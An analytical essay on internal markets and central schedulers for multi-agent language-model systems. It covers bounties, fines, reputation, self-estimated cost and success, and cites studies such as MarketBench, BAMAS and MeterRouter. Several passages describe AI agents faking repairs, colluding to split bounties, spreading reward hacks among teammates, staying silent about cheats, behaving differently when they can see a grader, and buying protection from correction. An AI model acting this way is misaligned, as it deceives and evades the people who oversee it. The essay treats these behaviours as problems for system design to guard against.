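A rival can profit by exposing a fake only if someone pays for the information. Suppose the user offers a bounty of 20 credits for each fake that a program reports, and a check costs five credits. Checking is then profitable only while more than a quarter of the work is fake. With a bounty of 100 credits, it is profitable until fakes fall to one in 20. If a check finds only one fake in ten because the faker is skilled, more than half of the work would have to be fake for checking to be profitable, even with the 100-credit bounty.

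The bounty for reporting faked work should come from a deposit that the faking program made earlier. If the user paid the bounty, a coding program could plant faults for a partner to report, and the two could split the money. With a deposit, they would only be splitting the coding program's own money.

The user also has to decide whether the rival is right. She can do this easily if the rival can show her that the report contains yesterday's total, since she only has to compare two numbers, but it is hard if the dispute is about a subtle choice in the accounts and both programs know more than she does. A skilled faker would then benefit from choosing fakes that are hard to explain.

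Experiments with teams of language models also raise doubts about how well exposure works. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by a trick that their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent used the trick. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work. The rates below come from several of the experiments, all with the same model.

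| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |

Payment would probably work like the "accepted" mark, because it also shows the other programs what succeeds, so a warning would help most before the user pays. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents still cheated, so even a good judge can't fully keep a cheat from spreading once others have seen it.

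None of Vaid's agents earned money by exposing a cheat, so rivals paid to expose cheats might do better. The choice of model also made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found that agents mostly said nothing to a teammate that cheated. In 60 mixed teams, 60 per cent cheated alongside a silent teammate and 65 per cent alongside an honest one, so the honest teammate's example didn't reduce cheating. Agents that disapproved usually told the user in their final report instead. Such reports would be more useful in a market, where the user controls the payments.

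### Withholding money, taxing and taking back ownership

If the user catches only one fake in ten, withholding payment from those she catches isn't enough. She could also fine the faker. If *d* is the fraction of fakes she catches, the fine that makes a fake worth no more than the honest repair is

(38 − 100*d*) / *d*

If the user catches one fake in ten, the fine needed to deter faking is 280 credits. If the user catches one in 50, it is 1,800. A program would have to deposit that amount before it could work, and honest newcomers might not have it. If the user also mistakes one honest repair in 50 for a fake, the larger fine costs the honest coder an average of 36 credits per turn, and faking is more profitable again. Larger fines can therefore make up for rare detection only if the user seldom accuses honest programs.

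Programs may also behave differently when they can see that someone is judging them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on flawed, automatically graded tasks. It behaved normally on ordinary requests but misbehaved when it could see the grader and had been told in the prompt that it would be graded. In tests of DeepSeek v4 Pro, the model's beliefs about the grader's ability affected whether it gamed a task. An internal market could keep prices and balances out of the programs' instructions and let separate code handle the bids. This might help with language models that have learned to chase grades, but the market would still select for programs that earn money by faking good work.

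Withholding new payments can also take a long time to affect a program with savings. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees to each of 20 agents, which together still held 96.7 per cent of the money 311 time steps later. A tax on wealth would reduce such savings. If a program gains 28 credits on every task and pays 1 per cent of its wealth each time, its savings level off at about 2,800. Nobody has to judge the program's work to apply the tax, but an honest program pays as much as a faker with the same income.

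Taking away a program's capabilities is more direct. The user can cancel the coder's access to the server without proving that it cheated or calculating a fine, and the coder then can't use its wealth to cause more damage there. But she loses a lot if no other program can do the work, as with the coder whose repairs fail every week. She can reduce this loss by keeping a simple competing program for each job and requiring programs to store their notes where others can read them.

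The powers to set taxes and cancel capabilities have to stay outside the market. If programs could buy them, the richest one could buy protection from correction. *Economy of Minds* avoids this by not selling changes to its rules. Even so, a program with better judgment than the user can keep her from seeing any reason to use these powers.

### Controls for markets between separate agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* is mainly about markets in which agents act for different people and companies, so some of its proposals solve problems that a single owner doesn't have. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that marketplaces issue signed credentials recording an agent's past work, which later buyers can check and regulators can revoke. They also want proof that certain accounts belong to a real person, because one person could otherwise create many false identities and claim extra shares of a common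 resource. Inside one system, the owner can record which programs exist and who created them.

Their plan for oversight fits an internal market better. Automated overseers watch the transactions, enforce simple rules and flag anything unusual. A second layer of automated systems can freeze accounts or payments while it gathers evidence. People review only the most complex, novel or serious cases. A tamper-proof record of every action supports the whole system. For the software assistant, the system could hold back the coder's payment whenever a report fails twice in a month.

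This saves the user's attention, but it sends her the cases she is least able to judge. If the coder understands the accounts better than both the overseer and the user, neither may notice anything to review. The overseers also need to be independent of the programs they watch, because an overseer that earned money from successful repairs would have the same incentive as the tester to stay quiet.

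Tomašev and colleagues also propose treating a group of coordinated agents as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. In an internal market, a user who discovers a fake could take back the profits of the whole chain. In the earlier example of a successful repair, this would return her full 100 credits. The planner and the searcher would then have a reason to avoid selling to a coder known for fakes. But the searcher would lose 35 credits even if its diagnosis was right, and the coder would only break even. Since an honest failure would have cost the coder 60 credits, faking a repair would still be safer than admitting failure unless the coder also paid a fine.

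## Whether programs can estimate the cost and value of their own work

An honest program can still bid too much or too little in an internal market if it misjudges its own work. Before the coder bids on a repair that pays 100 credits, it has to estimate its chance of success and the tokens it will use. If it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and spends ten credits on tokens, the turn is worth 70 credits to it on average.

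A rival coder spends the same on tokens and succeeds only half the time, but it estimates its chance of success at 95 per cent. The turn is worth 40 credits to the rival, but it bids 85 and wins. Under the second-price rule it pays 70, so it loses an average of 30 credits per turn. The system also loses 30 credits of value each time, because the better coder would otherwise have done the work. With 300 credits in savings, the rival lasts for about ten repairs. If its replacement runs on the same language model, it may be just as overconfident.

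Auctions also favour overestimates when the bidders are right on average. If a turn is worth 60 credits to each of ten equally good coders, and each estimates its value at either 40 or 80 with equal chance, the winning bid will almost always be 80. Economists call this the winner's curse.

### Calibration and discrimination

A program is calibrated if its stated chances of success match its results, so that about 70 per cent of the repairs it rates at 70 per cent succeed. But a coding program that succeeds in 70 per cent of all repairs could state 70 per cent every time and be perfectly calibrated, and its bids would not show which repairs suit it. A market also needs discrimination, which means higher estimates for the jobs that go on to succeed. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing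 scores 0.5 and perfect foresight scores 1.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model attempt 100 difficult coding tasks and another copy estimate its chance of success. After reading the finished code, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73 per cent chance on average, but the true success rate was 35 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77 per cent against a true rate of 22, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 against 27. A bidder has to make its estimate before the work starts. The three models' estimates at that stage scored only 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 for telling successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance level. With 100 tasks, much of the difference from 0.5 could be luck.

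Calibration is easier to fix than discrimination. A standard statistical correction reduced the average gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's stated and actual chances from 42 percentage points to one. The correction couldn't improve discrimination, because it shifts the estimates without changing their order.

### What MarketBench measured

*MarketBench*, by Andrey Fradkin and Rohit Krishnan, tested whether models can supply the estimates a market needs. It used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. Each of six models was given the problem and the commands that would test the fix, then estimated its chance of succeeding in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use.

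| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

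Only the two Claude models predicted their results better than a forecaster that always gives the average success rate. All six models underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 30. Some of this error may come from the test itself. The prompt described only the task, not the command line and repeated test runs the models used to do it, so their estimates may have been for a shorter job.

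The GPT models were too cautious here, although GPT-5.2-Codex was far too confident on the harder tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used. The prompts differed, but stated confidence seems to change only slightly with difficulty.

Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the estimates into bids. In each simulated auction, one model bid for a job against a hidden maximum price, drawn at random between zero and one dollar. If its bid was below the maximum, it got the job at the maximum price, with a penalty of two dollars for failure. The bid at which a model breaks even is

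bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

where *p* is its stated chance of success. Leaving out tokens, a model that states 93 per cent bids 15 cents, and one that states 63 per cent bids $1.16, which can never win. With the true rate of 81 per cent, both would bid about 48 cents. Gemini won 85 per cent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5 per cent. GPT-5.2 earned 0.6 cents per task, against 38.5 cents if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Gemini earned the most, about 30 cents, but it had no rivals in these auctions, so its overconfidence couldn't take work from a better model.

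In a second experiment, all six models bid for 50 of the tasks. A formula combined each model's price, stated chance of success and expected cost into a score, and the model with the highest score made the first attempt. If that attempt failed, a different model could try once.

| Method | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market, with each model told its past record | 28 |
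| One central model assigns the tasks to the same six | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with better tools | 37 |

The two runs of the same market differ by six tasks, more than the gap between the market and most of the alternatives. The experiment therefore can't rank the approaches, though it suggests that better tools matter more than better bidding. *MarketBench* attributes the drop in the second run mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won often and did poor work.

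In the single-bidder test, telling the models their past records raised their average stated chance of success from 72.7 to 80.6 per cent, close to the true 79.0. But average profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task, since a model's overall success rate doesn't show which tasks it will fail.

### Why token costs are hard to predict

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, let eight models inspect the code before estimating how many tokens they would use. Every model's estimates were still too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. Estimating cost GPT-5.2 less than 6 per cent as much as the task itself, but it cost two older Claude models more than twice as much as the task. Even at 6 per cent, ten bidders would together spend more than half as much on estimates as the winner spends on the work.

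Token use is hard to estimate partly because the same model on the same task can use up to 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another, depending on what it finds and how often it tries again. This variation limits how much a better forecaster can help before the work begins. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate forecaster on records of earlier runs. For GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, the forecaster's average error before the start was 144,000 tokens, against 152,000 for the model's own estimate. With updates during the work, the errors fell to 80,000 and 126,000.

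Programs can estimate their costs more easily when a task is sold one turn at a time. The coder can bid after the searcher has found the cause of the fault, when much of the uncertainty has gone, whereas a program that bids for the whole repair must also estimate the cost of the search.

The separate forecaster also estimated its own uncertainty more accurately. The ranges it gave before work started were meant to contain the actual cost 90 per cent of the time, and they did so 82 per cent of the time. The models' own ranges did so 53 per cent of the time.

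### Bidding with a schedule

A single bid also hides a choice, because a program can often raise its chance of success by using more tokens. *MarketBench* proposes that each program submit a schedule instead, listing its chance of success and expected time at several token budgets, with a sketch of how it would use them. Here is a possible schedule for the coder, with 1,000 tokens costing one credit:

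| Token budget | Chance of success | Net value if a repair is worth 100 credits | Net value if it is worth 1,000 credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 30 | 390 |
| 30,000 | 70% | 40 | 670 |
| 100,000 | 80% | −20 | 700 |

The user should buy 30,000 tokens of work for an ordinary repair and 100,000 for an important one. With a single bid, she would get whichever budget the coder had assumed. The difference can be large. In one *MarketBench* run with twice the time limit and different tools, GPT-5.2 solved 35 tasks instead of 24 and used 321 million tokens instead of 4.4 million.

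A schedule requires several accurate estimates, and programs struggle to give even one. *MarketBench* leaves schedules for later work. An outside model could draw up the schedule instead. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) fits a statistical model to language models' answers to mathematics questions. The statistical model's predictions of success and token use then guide the choice of set-up and token budget before the work starts.

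### Reputation

A program's past results can be used to check its estimates of its own work. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, give the example of two data centres. One charges £10 and always finishes the job, while the other charges £5 but finishes only one job in ten, which averages £50 per finished job. Their auction combines each bidder's costs and its own estimate of its reliability with other participants' reports, so it doesn't rely on the bidder's estimate alone. This takes extra computation. Finding the best allocation took up to a minute with 50 agents and six tasks, and hours for larger problems.

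Diagon, the test market in which 25 language-model agents hire one another, combines sealed bids with reputation. Each agent starts with one dollar and receives two tasks a round, which it must offer to the others. Bidders submit a price and a short plan, and the hiring agent chooses among them by price, plan and reputation. An agent's reputation is its record of payments made and received.

*When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) compared this market with a setup in which each agent did its own tasks. After 24 rounds, the trading agents had an average of $166 each and the others had $50.50. Wealth was also more equal among the trading agents, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 against 0.42 (0 means all agents have the same amount and 1 means one agent has everything). Contracts were less evenly spread, with a few agents winning many of them.

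Some of the gap in wealth comes from the paper's formula for rewards. An agent that hired another received the full reward for the task regardless of the quality of the work, while an agent working alone received the reward multiplied by its score. The success rates, 59 per cent with trade and 50 per cent without, are a fairer measure of the gain.

Bids reflected habit as well as cost. Although all the agents could use the same worker models at the same prices, the median bid was about $2.50 from DeepSeek agents and $4 to $5 from Claude and GPT agents. Agents with better records grew richer, and reputation helped to predict which jobs would end in underpayment, even after allowing for the quality of the work. But reputation was noisy, because an agent that did adequate work for a harsh judge carried the bad mark to its next bid. New agents had no record, which in an internal market would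 add to the handicap of having little money.

These figures come from three runs of the market. Liu and colleagues also ran a variation once in which each contract covered a single unit of work instead of ten, and agents went bankrupt because deciding on a deal cost more than the deal earned. The software assistant could have the same problem, because its programs would trade many small steps.

### Penalties for failure

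An auction that simply asks programs how reliable they are invites exaggeration. If the most reliable bidder gets the job and earns a fixed sum for success, every bidder should claim certainty. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, solve this by making the payment depend on the outcome. Their example has a task worth 210 to the buyer and three bidders:

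| Bidder | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

Bidder 3 wins. If it succeeds, it receives 100, which is 210 minus the next-best value of 110. If it fails, it pays 110. Its average profit after costs is 19, exactly how much it improves on the next-best choice, and the buyer ends up 110 ahead either way.

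If bidder 1 now claims a 90 per cent chance, it wins, receives 81 for success or pays 129 for failure, and loses 54 on average. Honest estimates are therefore the most profitable. But bidder 1 would lose the same 54 if it sincerely believed the 90 per cent estimate, so the rule corrects an overconfident program only if the program learns from its losses or goes bankrupt. A newcomer must also deposit enough to cover the penalty. The steps of a repair also depend on one another, and Porter and colleagues proved that in such cases no rule with all the properties they wanted makes honesty the best choice whatever the others report.

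Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models learn from such losses. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, about half of which it could complete, paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. Every model's decisions made sense given its estimates of its chance of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to refuse more contracts and earned much more, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting them and roughly broke even. The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious, and they got only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete.

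### When outside scoring replaces the bids

The system can correct programs' estimates instead of waiting for the programs to learn. Google DeepMind's sequential auctions did this with trained bidding networks, which need many tasks with known results. In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) ask each model how confident it is, adjust that confidence using the model's accuracy on similar public test questions, and subtract a penalty for cost and speed. The model with the highest score gets the step, without any payment.

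| Test | Strong single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| Scientific programming | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| Questions about scientific papers | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| Mathematics with images | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse than one model working alone on four of the five tests. The correction helped on all five, though the gain on the 30-problem mathematics competition was a single answer. It helped least with scientific programming, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to training the correction on a different kind of code. An internal market would have the same problem whenever its user gave it a new kind of work.

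*MarketBench* would go further and score each bid using the bidder's past accuracy, its reputation for similar tasks and how often an independent checker accepted its work. The score would still depend on the bid. If the coder has succeeded at only half the repairs for which it claimed a 90 per cent chance of success, the system treats a claim of 90 per cent as 50 per cent, but the coder can still indicate that one repair is easier than another.

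The bids lose their purpose when the scorer reads the task and predicts the result itself. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) has reached that point. A small language model processes the request, simple predictors trained on its internal activity estimate each candidate's chance of success and cost, and the system picks the candidate with the highest

value of a correct answer × chance of success − cost

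This is the quantity that Porter and colleagues' auction maximises, but no candidate reports anything. The system is a central scheduler.

Between these cases, the useful measure is how much the bids improve the scorer's own estimate. If the two sources make unrelated errors, the best weight for the bid is

(scorer's error)² / ((scorer's error)² + (bid's error)²)

If bids are typically wrong by 30 percentage points and the scorer's estimates by 10, the bid should get a weight of 10 per cent. Including it reduces the typical error from 10 points to about 9.5, which may not justify the tokens the bidders spent. If both are typically wrong by 10 points, the bid should get a weight of one half, and the error falls to about 7 points.

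A market could keep its payments even after the scorer starts choosing the winner. But if the scorer also sets the prices, the searcher earns the scorer's estimate of its diagnosis's value, and the coder's judgement of the diagnosis no longer affects the payment. Bids remain valuable where a program has information that the scorer would have to spend computing power to read. A coder with the report's whole source code already in its working memory can judge a repair with little computation, while a central scorer would first have to read the same files.

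## Internal market or central scheduler

The classic argument for markets starts from private knowledge, such as the coder's knowledge of the source code. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that finding the best use of resources would be only a matter of logic if someone knew all the facts, but no one does. Each person knows about particular machines, stocks and customers, and a planner's statistics lose these details by lumping unlike things together.

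Prices let people respond to changes they don't know about. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why the price rose.

*Markets and Computation* applies the argument to computers, where a central planner has to collect the knowledge and then do all the calculation. Suppose each of the assistant's five programs holds 40,000 tokens of its own notes and files, and the shared description of the task takes 5,000. A scheduler that read everything before deciding would read 205,000 tokens. In an auction, each program would read only the description, which comes to 25,000 tokens in all.

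However, the scheduler could collect one line from each program on what it could do and how much computing power it would need, as a bid without money. A company might hide its true costs from a government planner, but programs with one owner have no incentive to do so unless the owner gives them separate incomes. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to collect information from the programs, but a weaker reason to make them pay each other. Payments penalize programs for bad estimates, but a scheduler can also detect bad estimates by comparing them with results. Payments also pass credit back to earlier steps, which is harder for a scheduler to do.

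Hayek also thought that even a single mind with all the data would need something like prices. It would have to attach a number to each scarce resource and adjust its plans by comparing those numbers. A scheduler can calculate such numbers, like the shadow prices described earlier, without trading.

### Why agoric computing never caught on

In an online debate about why agoric computing never became popular, several participants thought that it solved a problem most software doesn't have. Markets are most useful when people with different goals need to cooperate, but the programs inside one company's system usually serve the same goal. An administrator can also measure how much memory and processor time each program uses and allocate them directly. And computing was so cheap compared with programmers' time that few people bothered to measure its use. That point is weaker for language models,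 which cost money each time they process text.

Markets can also create waste. One participant described a program that holds a table of data and answers queries about it. For efficiency, the system keeps only one copy, which makes the program a monopolist. Suppose a query costs one credit to answer and is worth 25 credits to the coder and ten to the tester. At a price of ten, the program sells to both and earns 18 credits. At 25, it sells only to the coder and earns 24. It therefore charges 25, and the system loses the nine credits of net value from answering the tester's query.

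A programmer could remove this loss by merging the table with the programs that use it. But the merged program would be a monopolist to its own customers, so the same reasoning would justify merging it with them, and so on until no market remained. The owner could instead require the table's program to charge only what a query costs. That program could then never earn back the cost of building the table, so the owner would have to do a central scheduler's job and decide which tables to subsidize.

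Another participant had heard complaints that a university charges its departments for rooms, and that some rooms stand empty because using them isn't worth the rent. A reader asked why the rent didn't fall until someone took them, as it would in an auction. The complaint is therefore better evidence against fixed prices than against markets.

Shneidman, Ng and colleagues looked at the same question for shared computers in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005). Research on pricing computer time flourished briefly in the late 1960s but faded because the schemes were complicated for what they achieved, and because one organisation usually controlled each machine and its users mostly cooperated.

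They thought markets were worth reconsidering for networks such as PlanetLab, a worldwide set of computers shared by research groups. Many independent organisations owned the machines, demand exceeded supply, and the network was too large for a committee to choose between jobs. A single AI system also has more demand than supply, but it usually lacks the other two conditions. By this reasoning, it is more like the shared computers of the 1960s than like PlanetLab.

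Shneidman and colleagues also listed obstacles that could make a market fail even where it was suitable. Buyers had to predict their needs minutes or days ahead and put a value on them. Sellers had to offer sensible bundles, since memory is useless without some processor time. Internal currencies tended to fail because heavy users ran out, others hoarded, and each newcomer's starting credit pushed up prices.

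Some of this is easier for programs, because they can bid one step at a time and base their valuations on the user's payment. But they still predict their own token use badly, and the currency problems are the same.

### Programs grouped into firms

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. Inside a firm, a worker usually changes departments because a manager said so, not because a price has changed. Coase's answer was that using prices has a cost, because someone has to find out what the prices are and each exchange needs its own negotiation and contract. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, under which the worker follows instructions within agreed limits. The firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

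Coase added that a sales tax makes firms larger, because it applies only to market transactions. The tokens used in auctions work like such a tax. Suppose the coder and the tester pass a faulty change back and forth six times. If every handover needs an auction in which five programs each read 5,000 tokens, the auctions use 150,000 tokens. If the pair buys the task once and shares the income, the single auction uses 25,000.

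Miller and Drexler accepted Coase's reasoning and expected small programs to form "firms" of their own, with simple rules for dividing the income. They described three scales of transaction:

- For the smallest, such as reading one file, even keeping accounts costs too much.
- For middling ones, such as one run of the tests, negotiation costs too much, but accounts help the firm to plan.
- For large ones, such as a whole repair, both can be worthwhile.

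They expected competition to set the boundaries, since firms that traded too much or too little internally would have higher costs. The result would be "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

*Where do transactions come from?* (Baldwin, 2007) suggests where to draw the boundaries between firms. People have to define, count and pay for whatever is sold, and this is usually easiest at the "thin crossing points" between modules, where little passes from one to the other. The searcher can hand over its diagnosis as one page of text, so that is a good place for a sale. The coder and the tester share files, test results and half-finished changes, so they belong in one firm. But a tester that shares the coder's income is no longer an independent check, so the user would need one from outside the firm.

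Planning inside firms can also work very well. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* notes that technology companies routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables. Data centres, for example, use optimisation software to assign jobs to machines. The essay treats the market as a slow outer check on such plans. A planner can optimise the wrong thing for years, but a company that loses money eventually fails, whatever its managers believed. The check is crude, because a bankruptcy doesn't show which of the company's decisions caused it.

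Selection may work better for programs than for companies. The essay argues that business doesn't steadily improve through selection because a successful company can't make an exact copy of itself, which software can do. An AI system could therefore contain several small schedulers, each directing its own group of programs, that compete for the user's jobs. Prices would be used only between the groups. But a user with one repair job a night would need months to learn which scheduler was best.

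### How central schedulers spend a budget

Recent central schedulers don't need a language model to manage the others. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes two decisions before any work begins. The first is which language models to use. It scores each model, then uses integer programming, which allows only whole numbers of models, to find the set with the highest total score that fits the budget. The scores are set so that one stronger model always counts for more than all the weaker ones the budget could buy.

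Suppose a call to the strong model costs 465 millionths of a dollar and a call to the weak model costs 170 millionths. The method always chooses at least two models.

| Budget (millionths of a dollar) | Models chosen | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Two weak | 340 |
| 700 | One strong, one weak | 635 |
| 1,000 | Two strong | 930 |

The second decision is whether the models work in a chain, side by side, as writer and critic, or under a planner's instructions. A small network makes this choice. Yang and colleagues trained it on records of earlier runs, rewarding success, penalising runs that went over budget and adding a bonus for money saved.

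BAMAS solved 82.6 per cent of a set of Python programming tasks at an average cost of $0.0005. MetaGPT, which gives language models the roles and procedures of a software company, solved 82.2 per cent for $0.0037, so BAMAS cost 86 per cent less. Much of this saving reflects how expensive MetaGPT is, since two copies of the strong model in a plain chain solved 80.8 per cent for $0.0010, about twice what BAMAS spent. On school mathematics, the plain chain was within 0.2 percentage points of BAMAS and cost only 13 per cent more.

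BAMAS went over budget on at most 3 per cent of the tasks in any test. It never chose the pattern with a planner, which Yang and colleagues attribute to that pattern's high cost and the risk that one bad plan ruins the whole job.

*MeterRouter* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) chooses one agent at a time. Before each step, a small network decides whether to stop. If it continues, it picks the next agent's role, its language model and which earlier agents' work it will read. When the agent finishes, the system subtracts the agent's actual cost from the budget, and the next decision depends on the money left.

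The remaining money also limits how much an agent can write. If $0.003 is left after the cost of reading, an agent can write at most 2,500 tokens with a model priced at $1.20 per million output tokens, or about 15,800 with one priced at $0.19. At every budget tested, spending stayed within the budget on at least 99.98 per cent of questions.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions in reasoning, mathematics and programming, letting it choose among three language models. They compared it with single models, BAMAS, and MasRouter, an earlier system that also picks models and connections.

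| Method | Average accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| MeterRouter, budget $0.05 | 66.7% | $0.0026 |
| MasRouter | 66.8% | $0.0142 |
| BAMAS | 56.2% | $0.0049 |
| MeterRouter, budget $0.005 | 61.4% | $0.0020 |
| One mid-priced model, reasoning step by step | 63.0% | $0.0018 |

MeterRouter matched MasRouter at 82 per cent lower cost. But with the tighter budget, it did slightly worse than the mid-priced model working alone and cost a little more. The single model had no spending limit on individual questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a scheduler needs some room in the budget to be worth using.

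BAMAS did badly here because it ranked the most expensive model first. That model answered only 53.4 per cent of the questions correctly on its own, while the mid-priced one answered 62.5 per cent correctly. Hayek saw the same weakness in planners, who rely on general statistics that may not fit the case at hand. MeterRouter avoided it by learning from results on each kind of question. It spent extra money on more agents for mathematics and on a stronger model for a broad test of knowledge.

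Neither method limits what agents do once they start delegating work themselves. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team of four agents in which two got stuck asking each other for clarification. They ran for eleven days and cost $47,000. Ye and Tan give each agent a contract that states its task, tools, token and time limits, and what counts as success. An agent that delegates work writes contracts for its helpers, whose combined budgets can't exceed its own.

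For example, a planner with 100 credits might keep ten in reserve and divide the rest according to difficulty, giving 15 to the searcher, 45 to the coder and 30 to the tester. If the searcher uses only eight, the other seven return to a shared pool. As with credit conservation, the total can't grow. But the searcher keeps none of the credits it saved, so its budget for the next job depends on the planner's judgement.

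In one test, a coder and a reviewer worked on 70 programming problems, once with contracts and once without.

| | Without contracts | With contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |

The agents with contracts used 90 per cent fewer tokens and solved five fewer problems. The difference in problems solved could be chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The token saving probably came mostly from the limit on rounds and from telling the agents how much they had left, since average use was far below the 50,000-token limit.

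In another test, on 50 research topics, the sum of the helpers' budgets never exceeded the total. One agent still used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000, because the system gets the token count for a language model call only when the call ends. An internal market that charged for tokens would have the same problem, and a program could end a long call in debt.

### One manager against three bidders

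Rohit Krishnan, who co-wrote *MarketBench*, compared a market with a central scheduler in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*. He tested three arrangements on 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and drawing material together. In the first, one strong model did everything. In the second, a manager model split each task among three workers, had the combined answer criticised and then revised it. In the third, three models bid for each task and a judge checked the winner's answer. If it failed, another model could try. Each model's reputation carried over to later tasks.

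| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Score on reasoning tasks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | 7.1 | $1.34 |
| One model | 7.2 | 5.1 | $1.69 |
| Manager and workers | 6.7 | 5.2 | $5.33 |

The market cost a quarter as much as the manager and scored higher. Its advantage came entirely from the reasoning tasks. The market and the single model tied overall, so the market must have averaged about one point lower than the single model on the other ten tasks. Much of the gain in reasoning came from one probability question, which only the market answered correctly. A ten-point difference on one of five questions would move the average by two points, which is the whole gap.

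The market did best on only one of the five coding tasks, and in four of its 15 coding runs no model took the job. Krishnan thinks the coding tasks needed one continuous line of thought, with the whole design in view. The manager did best on the task that split most cleanly into parts.

Readers of Strange Loop Canon objected that only the market had a judge and a second chance, though any arrangement could use both. One concluded that the bidding did nothing. Suppose two models each solve 60 per cent of problems and fail independently. If a judge spots every failure and passes the problem to the other model, the pair solves 84 per cent. If the second model can solve only 30 per cent of the problems that defeat the first, the pair still solves 72 per cent. Neither figure depends on which model goes first, so bids would add nothing except perhaps a lower cost.

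Krishnan replied that the judge was far from perfect and that his aim was to find a good way to organise models. But he too attributed the gain to a different model being able to try after the first had failed. He could test the objection by keeping the same judge and second attempts but running the models in a fixed order.

Another reader pointed out that costs are more predictable with a manager than with a market, where programs can make repeated attempts at a hard task. Krishnan agreed that a manager suits routine tasks that people know how to divide.

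A third objection was that suppliers charge less for text a model has already read, which is called caching. If one model plays several experts in a single session, the supplier charges full price for the shared material once, but if three models bid, it charges full price three times. Another reader countered that experts played by one model will tend to make the same mistakes.

The experiment provides little evidence about schedulers such as BAMAS and MeterRouter, because its manager was a language model that divided up every task, a pattern BAMAS learned to avoid. Google DeepMind didn't test its auctions against a trained scheduler either. A fair comparison would give the market and the scheduler the same models, judge, number of attempts and training tasks.

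### Which conditions favour a market

Private knowledge matters more than the number of programs. Suppose *n* programs share a task description of *t* tokens, and each also holds *k* tokens that the others haven't read. A scheduler that reads everything reads *t* + *n* × *k* tokens, while the bidders together read *n* × *t*. The auction uses fewer tokens when

*k* > *t* × (1 − 1/*n*)

With a description of 5,000 tokens, the break-even point is 4,000 tokens of private material per program for five programs and 4,950 for 100. Copies of one model with short instructions have far less than that, so a scheduler can read their instructions. Programs that have each spent an hour working in different files have far more. But the scheduler doesn't need to read the files if one-line reports from the programs are good enough.

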